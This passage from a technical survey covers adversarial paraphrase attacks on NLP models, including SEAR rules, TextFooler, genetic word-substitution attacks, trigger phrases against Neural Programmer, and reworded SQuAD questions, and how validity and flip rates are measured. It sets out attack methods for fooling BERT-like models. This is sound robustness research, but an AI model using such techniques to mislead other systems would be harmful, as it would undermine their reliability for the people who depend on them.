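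Contracting "is" after "what", "who" or "whom" flipped another 70 predictions, or 1%. The model correctly answered "chum salmon" to "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" but answered "keta" to "What's the oncorhynchus also called?" The passage mentions "chum salmon, Oncorhynchus keta", so the wrong answer is part of the fish's Latin name. This is a milder mistake than answering a question about length with a population, but each counts as one flip.

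A broader version, What VBZ → What's, flipped 2%. VBZ is the tag for third-person singular present-tense verbs, such as "is" and "has". Read literally, the rule would also turn "What causes rain?" into "What's rain?", which is a different question. The 90% filter allows a minority of such cases.

Conversational openings also changed the model's answers, with "So what" and "And what" each flipping 2% of them. Adding "And" before "What did Tesla develop in 1887?" changed the answer from "an induction motor" to "laboratory".

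### The rules for images and film reviews

The visual question-answering model chose among four answers. The sentiment classifier was fastText, a small model that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and tested it on sentences from IMDB, because models are commonly applied to text from a slightly different source than their training data. In the table, WP stands for a word such as "what" or "who", ADV for an adverb and DET for a determiner such as "the".

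| Task | Rule | Example after the change | Output before and after | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which color is the jet?" | Gray, White | 3.9% |
| Images | WP VBZ → WP's | "Who's holding the baby" | Woman, Man | 3.3% |
| Images | color → colour | "What colour is the jet?" | Gray, Blue | 2.2% |
| Images | ADV is → ADV's | "Where's the jet?" | Sky, Airport | 2.1% |
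| Reviews | is → was | "It was a really good show to watch." | positive, negative | 4% |
| Reviews | movie → film | "This is not film making." | negative, positive | 2% |
| Reviews | film → movie | "Excellent movie." | positive, negative | 1% |
| Reviews | this → that | "Now that is a movie I really dislike." | negative, positive | 1% |
| Reviews | DET NOUN is → it is | "It is terrible" | negative, positive | 1% |

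Together, the four image rules flip more than 10% of the model's correct predictions. Two of them are contractions, which the reading model also handled poorly, even though its input is paragraphs rather than pictures.

In the published examples for the sentiment classifier, changing "movie" to "film" moved the output toward positive, and the reverse change moved it toward negative. This suggests that the classifier had learned to associate "film" with praise, perhaps because admiring reviewers on Rotten Tomatoes used the word more. If a model mostly adds up evidence from individual words, such a word can change its answer when a sentence is close to the boundary between positive and negative. It is more surprising that "Excellent movie." was close to that boundary.

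The percentages don't measure how often a rule changes the answer on the inputs it applies to. Nie (2019), writing up a Stanford reading group's discussion of the paper, points out that if only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", a 2.2% flip rate would mean that the British spelling changed the answer to every one of them. By contrast, nearly every SQuAD question ends in a question mark, so the "??" rule applied almost everywhere, and about 97% of the correct answers survived it. A flip rate measures a rule's effect on a whole data set, which is useful for deciding what to fix first. Comparing how sensitive a model is to different rewordings requires dividing each rule's flips by the number of inputs it changes.

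### Machines against people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. The first compared crowdworkers with the algorithm at rewording single examples to change the model's prediction. For each task, the researchers drew 100 examples that the model had answered correctly and showed each to three workers. Each worker had ten attempts per example, saw the result of each attempt, and then picked the successful rewrite closest to the original. For the algorithm, the researchers used its highest-scoring rewrite that changed the prediction. In a third condition, workers chose the closest of the algorithm's top five such rewrites.

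At least ten other workers then rated each submission from 1 ("completely unrelated") to 5 ("exactly the same meaning"). A submission counted as a success if its median rating was 4 or more. The figures are percentages of 300 attempts per task.

| Task | Workers alone | Algorithm alone | Workers choosing from the algorithm's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 34 | 36 | 45 |
| Reviews | 25 | 26 | 33 |

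The algorithm did about as well as the workers, and combining the two did clearly better than either alone. The translation score often ranks a good rewrite in the top five but not first, and a person can spot it quickly.

People and the algorithm found different failures. In roughly a third of the attempts, one succeeded and the other failed. The algorithm's rewrites differed from the original by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about images and 9.0 for reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for people's rewrites. The algorithm changed the model's answer by replacing "What kind of meat" with "What sort of meat", which workers did not find. One worker turned "How many suitcases?" into "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which requires seeing the picture. Another changed "Also great directing and photography." to "Photography and directing were on point." The algorithm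 rarely produces such rewrites because it relies on translation, which tends to keep the order of a sentence. SCPN, which rewrites sentences into chosen structures, can produce some of them. The translation models were also inaccurate on long texts, which restricted the method to single sentences.

In the second study, 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or NLP wrote replacement rules themselves. An interface showed them how many mistakes each rule caused and which sentences it changed. The researchers asked them to cause as many mistakes as possible with rules that preserved meaning, and to submit their best ten. Each expert then reviewed 20 SEARs per task and accepted only those that preserved meaning. When an expert rejected a rule, the algorithm recomputed the rest of its selection. Only the first ten accepted rules counted.

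The experts' own rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions for images and 3.3% for reviews, while the SEARs that the same experts accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. That is nearly five times as many for images and a little over three times as many for reviews, though the paper reports 3 to 4 times in its introduction and four times in its abstract. Adding the experts' rules to the accepted SEARs raised the share of flipped predictions only slightly, to 15.7% and 12.5%. The experts also spent less time reviewing SEARs than inventing rules, at 10.1 minutes against 16.9 for images and 5.4 against 12.9 for reviews.

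The comparison favors the algorithm in some ways. The experts had about 15 minutes per task, while the algorithm had already tried its candidates on the validation data. Only half of the experts tried rules with part-of-speech tags for images, although the two image rules in the table that flip the most predictions both use them. For reviews, 36% tried such rules. Nie adds that linguists would have been a better choice of experts. They might well have written better rules, since they are trained to notice regular variation in language, but they too would have had to guess which variations the model could not handle.

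### Do the rules keep the meaning?

On average, the experts accepted only 8.69 of the 20 SEARs for images. Only four image rules, the ones in the table above, were approved by at least 20 of the 26 experts. All 20 rules had passed the 90% filter, so the translation score overestimates how often a rule is harmless. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". Another replaced plural verbs with "is", producing "Where is the water bottles". A third dropped "on" after a verb and left "What are the planes parked?" Ribeiro and colleagues say that the scorer penalizes changed prepositions too little and favors common words. They conclude that a person still has to vet the rules.

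For reviews, the experts accepted 17.32 rules out of 20 on average, and at least 20 experts accepted each rule in the table, including "is" → "was". The rate is high partly because these rules have fewer tags and are easier to check, but it also suggests that the experts judged the sentences as film reviews. The rules keep the reviewer's verdict but can lose part of the meaning, as the change of tense did in the Ray Charles example. "It is atrocious" no longer says that the reviewer disliked the dialog. Such rules are fair tests of a sentiment classifier because the correct label stays the same, but that does not make the sentences semantically equivalent.

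The rating scale allows the same ambiguity. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects that studies of this kind often ask judges how similar two texts are instead of whether the change preserved the meaning. Two sentences that differ only in tense are very similar, even if the change in tense alters the meaning.

Rules that are harmless for one task can fail badly on another. Thorne and colleagues applied SEARs to fact verification, where a system checks a short claim against Wikipedia. One set of rules came from the film-review experiment, and the others came from the best system in a fact-checking competition. The researchers checked about 100 claims per set to see whether the grammar was correct and the label still fitted. Only 50.0% of claims passed with the film-review rules and 62.5% with the best-performing set, compared with 97.0% of unmodified claims.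 Typical errors were changing "a" to "the" and deleting "only", which usually do no harm in a film review but do in a factual claim.

Thorne and colleagues also scored the potency of each attack by multiplying the average shortfall from a perfect score by the share of correct claims. The best SEARs left a shortfall of 57.84%, compared with 44.79% for unmodified claims. Multiplying by the share of correct claims reduced these figures to 36.15 for the SEARs and 43.46 for the unmodified claims. The measure is harsh on SEARs, because their inventors meant them to be used with a human reviewer, who would have thrown out many of the bad rules, but it does show what the algorithm produces without one.

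Later researchers have tried to automate more of that check. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, criticize SEARs for lacking an explicit entailment test. They keep a reworded medical question only if an entailment model finds that it and the original imply each other. They then use a second language model and a clinical expert as further checks.

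### Rules that repair the input

Developers can fix the failures that SEARs expose by retraining on rewritten examples, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) instead use rules to rewrite the model's input, without changing the model. They studied models that turn camera images and a natural-language instruction into robot movements. In simulation, one such model turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui scored thousands of phrasings and had a large language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Another model then used these rules to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot started. On twelve tasks not used to make the rules, this raised one robot model's success rate by a relative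 16 to 27%, for both convoluted and natural phrasings.

They also found that adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so no fixed replacement rule for that word suits both.

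## Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning, and counting failures

Researchers have often mixed three standards for judging whether a rewrite is valid. The two texts may have to mean exactly the same thing, call for the same label on a task, or have the same answer in a given context, such as one passage or photograph. Each standard counts a different set of rewrites as equivalent (SemEq(x, x′) = 1), so the same model can have very different failure rates depending on the standard.

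### Three standards of equivalence

In logic, two sentences are paraphrases only if their meanings are identical, but Bhagat and Hovy (2013) point out in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence. Replacing "seat" with "accommodate" in "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each" hardly changes the meaning, while "cram in" adds a complaint. Bhagat and Hovy accept both rewrites and call such approximate matches quasi-paraphrases. They list 25 kinds of change that produce them and had two annotators judge ten sentence pairs of each kind. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym swaps, 85% of changes between active and passive, and 70% of changes of tense, but only 30% of swaps between a device and its user, such as "the pilot took off" and "the plane took off". These percentages are rough because there were only ten pairs of each kind.

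One of the 25 kinds replaces an action with its possible result, so "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube". The annotators accepted 70% of these changes. A program that sorts news by topic should give both sentences the same label, but a program that uses them to answer "Who owns YouTube?" should not treat them alike.

Replacing a word with a full synonym can also change the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, an audit by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore". The meaning stays the same, but a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English should change its output.

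Of the three standards, the same-answer standard depends most on the particular input. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, one human rewrite changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" The two questions have the same answer only if every suitcase in the photograph is on the shelf.

Studies of classifiers mostly use the same-label standard. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), for example, three workers marked each rewritten review as positive or negative, and validity was the share of rewrites whose majority label matched the original's. A matching label is enough to show that a classifier made a mistake on the rewrite, but not that the change in wording caused it.

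### Word similarity as a stand-in for meaning

An attack may try thousands of rewrites, too many for people to check. Word-substitution attacks, which replace single words until a classifier makes a mistake, therefore rely on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. An embedding represents each word as a vector, and the cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings learned from ordinary text can place "good" close to "bad", because the two words appear in similar sentences. Counter-fitting corrects for this by moving the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms farther apart. The attacks treat words that are close in the corrected space as synonyms.

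Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built an early attack of this type in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It picks a word, finds its eight nearest neighbors, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding text. It then inserts whichever moves the classifier furthest toward the wrong label. A genetic algorithm combines the most promising altered texts and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds, changing at most a fifth of the words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. In one review, it replaced "terrible acting, terrible plot" with "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" with "youngsters", which switched the prediction from negative to positive.

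TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2020, considers replacing a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbors that have a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5. It also compares the text before and after a swap using a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, and requires the two vectors to have a similarity of at least 0.878.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how far such scores can be trusted. Many words have several senses, each with its own synonyms. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" can replace "recommend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense of the word. They examined PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and ignores word sense. Of about 26,600 replacements it made in news texts, 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% in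 a wrong one. An automatic tool decided which sense applied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The embedding space offered even fewer real synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbors, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms for the word's intended sense and 1.01 for its other senses. About 27 of the 30 had no relation to the word listed in WordNet, although WordNet surely omits some usable near-synonyms.

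Chiang and Lee then tested whether a similarity threshold could pick out the good swaps. On their measure, a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Cosine similarity scored 0.980 at separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms, as counter-fitting should ensure, but only 0.627 at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.433 at separating them from other forms of the same word, because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any synonym is. A higher threshold therefore favors grammatical errors such as "I highly recommends it". The sentence encoder was no better. Its similarity score fell about as much for antonym swaps as for synonym swaps, since most of the text stayed the same.

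### What human judges decided

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 rewritten reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. Morris and colleagues asked a larger group about meaning instead of sentiment. For each combination of attack and data set, they drew 100 successful rewrites and showed each to ten crowdworkers next to the original, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 (agree).

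TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and those from the attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, so neither attack reached 4. For example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label for the review from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording. However, on average only about five of the ten judges chose the same point on the scale.

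In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had workers judge one word swap at a time. They thought that people comparing two long documents would overlook a few changed words, so they showed workers fragments of about eleven words with the change highlighted. Workers rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining the task. In the final study, the average rating reached "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, and 7% and 3% of those made by two attacks that take their replacement words from BERT.

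Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every swap in it was valid. If v is the share of valid swaps and p(i) the probability that an attack changes i words, then

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ_i p(i) vⁱ.

A TextFooler attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and about 1% if it changes three. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the number of words that attacks actually changed and estimated that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks preserve the meaning, depending on the attack method.

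The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit this is false but argue that their estimate is still generous, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even when each change is acceptable alone. But if valid swaps cluster, so that some texts have good synonyms for every important word and others have none, more attacks will consist entirely of valid swaps than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where a quarter of the texts had only valid swaps and the rest had none, a quarter of the attacks would be valid.

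Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about the labels and meaning of film and service reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. For two of the attacks, they labeled only 55.4% of texts correctly, just above the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows how much TextFooler's result depends on the question asked.

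| Study | Question to the judges | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? (1 to 5) | Average 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does this one swap preserve the meaning? (1 to 7) | 24% of swaps rated above 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Does the rewrite preserve the meaning? (1 to 4) | Average 2.47 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Is the review positive or negative? | 85.9% correct |

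TextFooler's rewrites are nearly as good as the originals if they only have to keep the same label, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Most of the rewrites are not fully synonymous with the originals, but they can still keep the label because a sentiment label depends on only a small part of what a review says.

Attacks add to the number of invalid rewrites because they keep trying until the prediction flips. A perfect sentiment classifier would flip only when the sentiment had changed, so all its apparent failures would come from invalid rewrites. In general, the more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are invalid. A human evaluation in *Double Perturbation* (2021) fits this pattern. Annotators gave the same sentiment label before and after a synonym swap for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of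 the altered sentences that the attack had constructed.

### Attack success under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues used their judges' ratings to set new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences (measured with a different encoder), and added a grammar checker. Judges now rated the rewrites 4.06 and 4.18 on average for two sets of film reviews and 3.94 for Yelp reviews, which was just under the target. On five data sets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop. With only the other two checks, the success rate was 52.9–87.1%.

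TextFooler had looked stronger than the earlier genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues because its checks were looser. Under the same stricter limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model.

Hauser and colleagues also found that, after each swap, TextFooler compares the new sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can drift far from the original in small steps. Requiring every version to stay close to the original, at the same threshold of 0.88, cut the success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 25.0% on news texts and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. With a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.90, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, respectively.

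Some failures survive all these checks. BERT correctly labeled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films", which doesn't change the sentiment. The true failure rate could also be higher than the remaining 5% to 15%, because a strict filter throws out some good rewrites. Hauser and colleagues found that their workers accepted many swaps that scored below the limits Morris and colleagues chose. But Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often produces wrong verb forms. When they damaged an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 grammatical news texts, the same grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. Some of the surviving failures are therefore responses to bad grammar.

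Rewrites by people also cause failures. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers replaced words by hand and made a classifier change its label in about half of the cases. They needed 10.9 queries on average, while some automatic attacks needed thousands. People can also distort a review's meaning, so some of these rewrites may have been invalid, but the result shows that flips are easy to find without embedding scores. The SEARs that experts had vetted one by one are stronger evidence that valid rewrites cause failures, since they still flipped 10.9% of correct predictions on reviews. Invalid rewrites explain most of the success rates above 80%, but not all the failures.

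### Correcting the headline rate for SCPN

SCPN rewrites whole sentences, so an embedding score for single words is of little use for checking its output. Iyyer and colleagues applied the same-label standard, under which a rewrite is valid if it keeps the original label. They asked three workers to label each of 100 randomly chosen rewrites that had fooled a classifier. A simple correction multiplies the share of broken examples by the share of valid rewrites.

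| System and data set | Broken, as reported | Valid rewrites | Broken, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN, SST | 41.8 | 77.1 | 32.2 |
| Back-translation, SST | 20.2 | 68.1 | 13.8 |
| SCPN, SICK | 33.8 | 77.7 | 26.3 |
| Back-translation, SICK | 20.4 | 81.0 | 16.5 |

SCPN keeps its lead, but a headline of more than two in five becomes one of less than a third.

The correction is approximate because validity is measured per rewrite, while "broken" is counted per input. An input broken by three rewrites still counts if at least one of them is valid. If each rewrite has a 77.1% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.229³, or about 99%, so the corrected figure is too low for such inputs. Labeling errors could push the figure either way. SST has only two labels, so workers who guess will match the original label half the time, which inflates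 measured validity, while mistakes on clear reviews lower it.

### Average, worst case, and right to wrong

Suppose a test has n inputs and k rewrites of each, and x_ij is the j-th rewrite of x_i. Let [·] equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The average flip rate is

A = (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_j [f(x_ij) ≠ f(x_i)],

and the worst-case flip rate is

W = (1/n) Σ_i max_j [f(x_ij) ≠ f(x_i)].

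A is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite changes the output, which matters to ordinary users who phrase their question once. W is the share of inputs for which at least one of the k rewrites changes the output, which matters when an attacker can keep trying.

Many studies count only changes from right to wrong. With y_i as the correct label, they replace the condition in the brackets with f(x_i) = y_i and f(x_ij) ≠ y_i. This leaves out changes from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another. For example, a classifier might get 80 of 100 inputs right. After each input is rewritten once, 10 correct predictions become wrong, 6 wrong ones become right, and the rest stay the same. The flip rate is 16%, the right-to-wrong rate is 10% of all inputs or 12.5% of those the classifier had right, and accuracy falls by only 4 points. A paper could report any of these figures as the effect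 of rewording.

Alzantot and colleagues measure failures as a share of the inputs that the model originally got right, while Iyyer and colleagues describe their figure as a percentage of held-out examples. If that means all held-out examples, and accuracy on them was close to the 83.1% measured on the test set, then SCPN broke about half of the SST examples that the classifier had labeled correctly.

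The 41.8% is also a worst-case figure over up to ten rewrites. Suppose that each rewrite has a 5.3% chance of breaking an input and that the ten rewrites are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.053)¹⁰ ≈ 0.42.

A classifier that withstands almost 95% of single rewrites would thus be "broken" on 42% of inputs if each input had ten rewrites. With the same 5.3% chance of failure per rewrite, five rewrites would break 24% of inputs and fifty would break 93%. Worst-case rates from studies that use different numbers of rewrites per input are therefore not comparable.

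Real rewrites are not independent, because they share most of their words and because some inputs lie so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change will flip them, while others never flip. If ten rewrites break 41.8% of inputs, the average failure rate per rewrite could be anywhere from 4.2%, if each broken input fails on exactly one rewrite, to 41.8%, if each fails on all ten. Because failures tend to cluster on the same inputs, the true average is probably above the 5.3% that independence would imply, but finding out how far above requires the results for each rewrite. The consensus score, devised for reworded questions about images, uses more of this information by checking whether a model is right on every question in a group.

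Worst-case counting also magnifies the effect of invalid rewrites. If just 2% of rewrites change the correct label, again independently, then 18% of inputs with ten rewrites each will have at least one that does. A perfect classifier would be counted as wrong on all of those inputs.

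## Reworded questions in reading comprehension

A sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, but a reading comprehension model picks a stretch of words from a passage. A reworded question can therefore lead it to many different wrong answers, especially if the new wording resembles the text around one of them.

### How a model picks its answer

The models that researchers tested on SQuAD are extractive, meaning that they copy the answer from the passage. Most of them estimate where the answer starts and where it ends. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a typical version. Their model, FastQA, gives the span from word s to word e the probability

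p(s, e) = p_s(s) · p_e(e | s),

where p_s(s) is the probability that the answer starts at s, and p_e(e | s) is the probability that it ends at e if it starts at s. The model returns the most probable span it finds. Training raises the probability of the correct span, but it doesn't require the model to use every word of the question. If a few words are enough to locate the answer in most training examples, the model can largely ignore the rest.

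Weissenborn and colleagues point out that a simple rule answers many reading comprehension questions by picking a phrase of the right type near words from the question. One of their examples is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage lists Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692) as examples of a wave of building described earlier. A careful reader would connect the list to that earlier description, but the rule just picks the date next to the church's name. Their system, FastQA, marks each passage word that also occurs in the question, which makes the rule easy to learn. It performed about as well as much more complicated systems.

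SQuAD suits the rule well. According to *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), most of its answers lie in sentences structured similarly to the question. This is probably because crowdworkers wrote the questions while looking at the paragraph.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found signs of the same tendency in BERT. They fine-tuned it separately on five question-answering data sets and tested each model on all five. The more of a question's words appeared in the passage, the more of the models answered it correctly. When the passage didn't contain the answer, high overlap made the models more likely to give one anyway. Sen and Saffari also wrote a program that looks only at the first word of the question and returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. On SQuAD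 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the program scored 30.0 F1 and BERT scored 75.6.

### Paraphrases made without consulting a model

The replacement rules of Ribeiro and colleagues came from a search for failures, so they can't show how often an ordinary rewording causes one. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built a test set without running any question-answering model. They made it in four steps:

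1. Split a SQuAD question into runs of one to six words and look these up in PPDB, an automatically compiled database of millions of paraphrases. Keep the replacements with an equivalence score above 0.25.
2. Give the question and one replacement to a neural paraphraser, which rewrites the question around the suggested word or phrase. Gan and Ng trained it on about 630,000 examples from the websites WikiAnswers and Quora.
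3. Discard any output that scores 0.95 or less on a measure of similarity to the original.
4. Show 3,000 of the remaining paraphrases to crowdworkers, two per paraphrase, who rate on a five-point scale whether the meaning is the same and whether the English is fluent.

Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if both workers agreed that the meaning was the same. They then chose one paraphrase at random for each original question, which left 1,062.

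Workers were told that two questions with the same meaning should have the same answer, so the test for inclusion was closer to a shared answer than to strict synonymy. One source question asks what the measures that the European Court of Justice "cannot uphold" are incompatible with. One generated paraphrase replaces "incompatible" with "inconsistent", which is harmless. Another says the court "has not been able to uphold" the measures, which describes its record instead of a limit on its powers, although the answer is probably the same. Workers judged 78.6% of the 3,000 paraphrases fluent, but fluency was not a condition for inclusion, so some of the 1,062 questions in the set may be awkward.

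Gan and Ng tested BERT and two older models, DrQA and BiDAF, on the original questions and their paraphrases. The last column is calculated from the models' exact-match scores, which count only answers identical to the reference.

| Model | F1, original questions | F1, paraphrased questions | Net loss of exact answers, out of 1,062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 40 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 22 |
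| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 42 |

The losses are small but occur in all three models. BERT had answered 888 of the original questions exactly, so it lost a net 4.5% of them.

Very slight rewording can cause a model to fail. One passage mentions a debate about whether a figure could be reached "as the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe flattened". Asked "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", a model correctly answered "flattened". When the question began "What was going on with subscriber numbers", it answered "growth". In another case, the answer changed from "Second law of thermodynamics" to "nonconservative forces" when "related to" replaced "associated with" in the question.

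### Borrowing words from a wrong answer

Gan and Ng wrote the second test set by hand to exploit the matching rule directly. They looked for SQuAD questions whose passages contained a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, then reworded those questions with words that appeared near the wrong answer. This produced 56 questions.

One passage reports that 826 instalments of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963", and later that the series was filmed in 1080i for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. The model answered "2009" to the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" When the question was reworded as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the answer changed to "1963".

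Each version of the question contains ten different words. The original shares two of them with the part of the passage about 1963 ("Doctor" and "Who") and two with the part about 2009 ("in" and "HDTV"). The reworded question still shares two with the part about 2009 but now shares five with the part about 1963, because it adds "since", "been" and "televised". Both years are the right type of answer and only "HDTV" rules out 1963, so a model that matches words will choose 1963 for the reworded question.

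The example therefore combines over-sensitivity with over-stability, since the new answer is a date that the question's most important word excludes.

| Model | F1, original questions | F1, reworded questions | Exact answers out of 56, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 46, 32 |
| DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 40, 22 |
| BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 42, 17 |

The original questions were not unusually difficult. BERT scored 91.00 on the full SQuAD development set, and the two older models did slightly better on these 56 questions than on the full set.

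The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the test had only 56 questions. BERT got 14 fewer answers exactly right after the rewording. The evidence for Gan and Ng's result would be weakest if all ten questions that BERT first got wrong had become right and 24 had gone from right to wrong. Even then, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.

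The size of the drop is much less certain. Each of the 56 questions is worth 1.8 percentage points of exact match, and the margin of error on BERT's 32 correct answers is about 13 points either way, even if the questions are treated as a random sample. *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2020) tested a smaller version of BERT on both sets. It scored 85.7 on the 1,062 paraphrases, close to the earlier result, but only 50.2 on the 56 questions, 13 points below the BERT model Gan and Ng used. The paper also trained four more versions, each with a different collection of machine-made questions and answers, none designed for paraphrases. Across the five versions, scores ranged from 50.2 to 59.0 on the 56 questions but only from 85.2 to 86.7 on the larger set. Small differences between models on the 56 questions therefore mean little.

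The set also can't show how common the problem is, because Gan and Ng don't say how many questions they examined to find 56 suitable ones. They describe a check by annotators only for the first set, so readers have to rely on the researchers' own judgment that the questions in the second set kept their meaning.

A competent reader would answer "2009" to both *Doctor Who* questions, so the rewrite meets the same-answer standard of neutrality. But Gan and Ng chose its words because they appeared near a wrong answer. Users who have not seen the passage would choose those words only by chance, so BERT's score of 63.18 is not an estimate of how it would do on ordinary rewordings. The paraphrases in the first set are better for estimating that.

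The original questions are also biased, but in favor of models that match words. Crowdworkers wrote them with the passage in view, often using words near the right answer, so they help such models more than questions from people who didn't know the passage would. Gan and Ng reworded questions using words near a wrong answer instead. A model's accuracy on ordinary users' questions would probably fall between its scores on the two sets, but those scores don't show where.

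### One filler word

Sen and Saffari tried a much simpler change, inserting "really", "definitely" or "actually", chosen at random, before the main verb of every test question. For example, "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who really was the Norse leader".

BERT's F1 score fell from 75.6 to 69.5 on SQuAD 2.0, from 73.5 to 67.6 on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and from 60.1 to 54.8 on a set of questions about news articles. On the other two data sets, it fell by about 2 points. Sen and Saffari describe the losses as 2 to 5 points, but their reported scores fell by 2.1 to 6.1.

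They compare this with an experiment in which they replaced half of the answers in the SQuAD training data with random strings from the same passages. The model trained on that data still scored 73.9, compared with 69.5 for filler words. The two scores are not directly comparable because the first covers only answerable questions, on which the ordinary model scored 78.5. Still, the drops of 4.6 points for noisy training data and 6.1 points for filler words support their conclusion that a single harmless word in the test questions lowered the score more than a lot of noise in training.

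Adding a word like "really" or "definitely" may sometimes change a question's meaning. "Who really was the Norse leader" can suggest that the person usually named was not the true leader, and a reader who knows that some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer might decide that this is one of them. Sen and Saffari used an automatic parser to place the words and describe no human check. Still, most people would give the same answer with or without "definitely", and real users often add such words.

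Whole phrases can lower accuracy far more when the tester chooses them using knowledge of the model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* tests Neural Programmer, a system that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations such as "max" or "first". The researchers used the same kind of word scores as in their ADDSENT analysis to find words that triggered the wrong operations, and built phrases from them. Adding "in not a lot of words" before each question cut accuracy from 33.5% to 20.6%, and adding it at the end cut accuracy to 10.0%. The word "not" triggered operations such as "next" and "last". The phrase "please answer", which contains no trigger words, left accuracy at 32.3% when placed before the question. Combining four of the harmful phrases gave a worst-case accuracy of 3.3%.

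### Answers that survive a changed question

A model that ignores much of the question should also keep its answer when someone removes or replaces an important word. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this by deleting words. If f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its answer y to question x, and x₋ᵢ is the question without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

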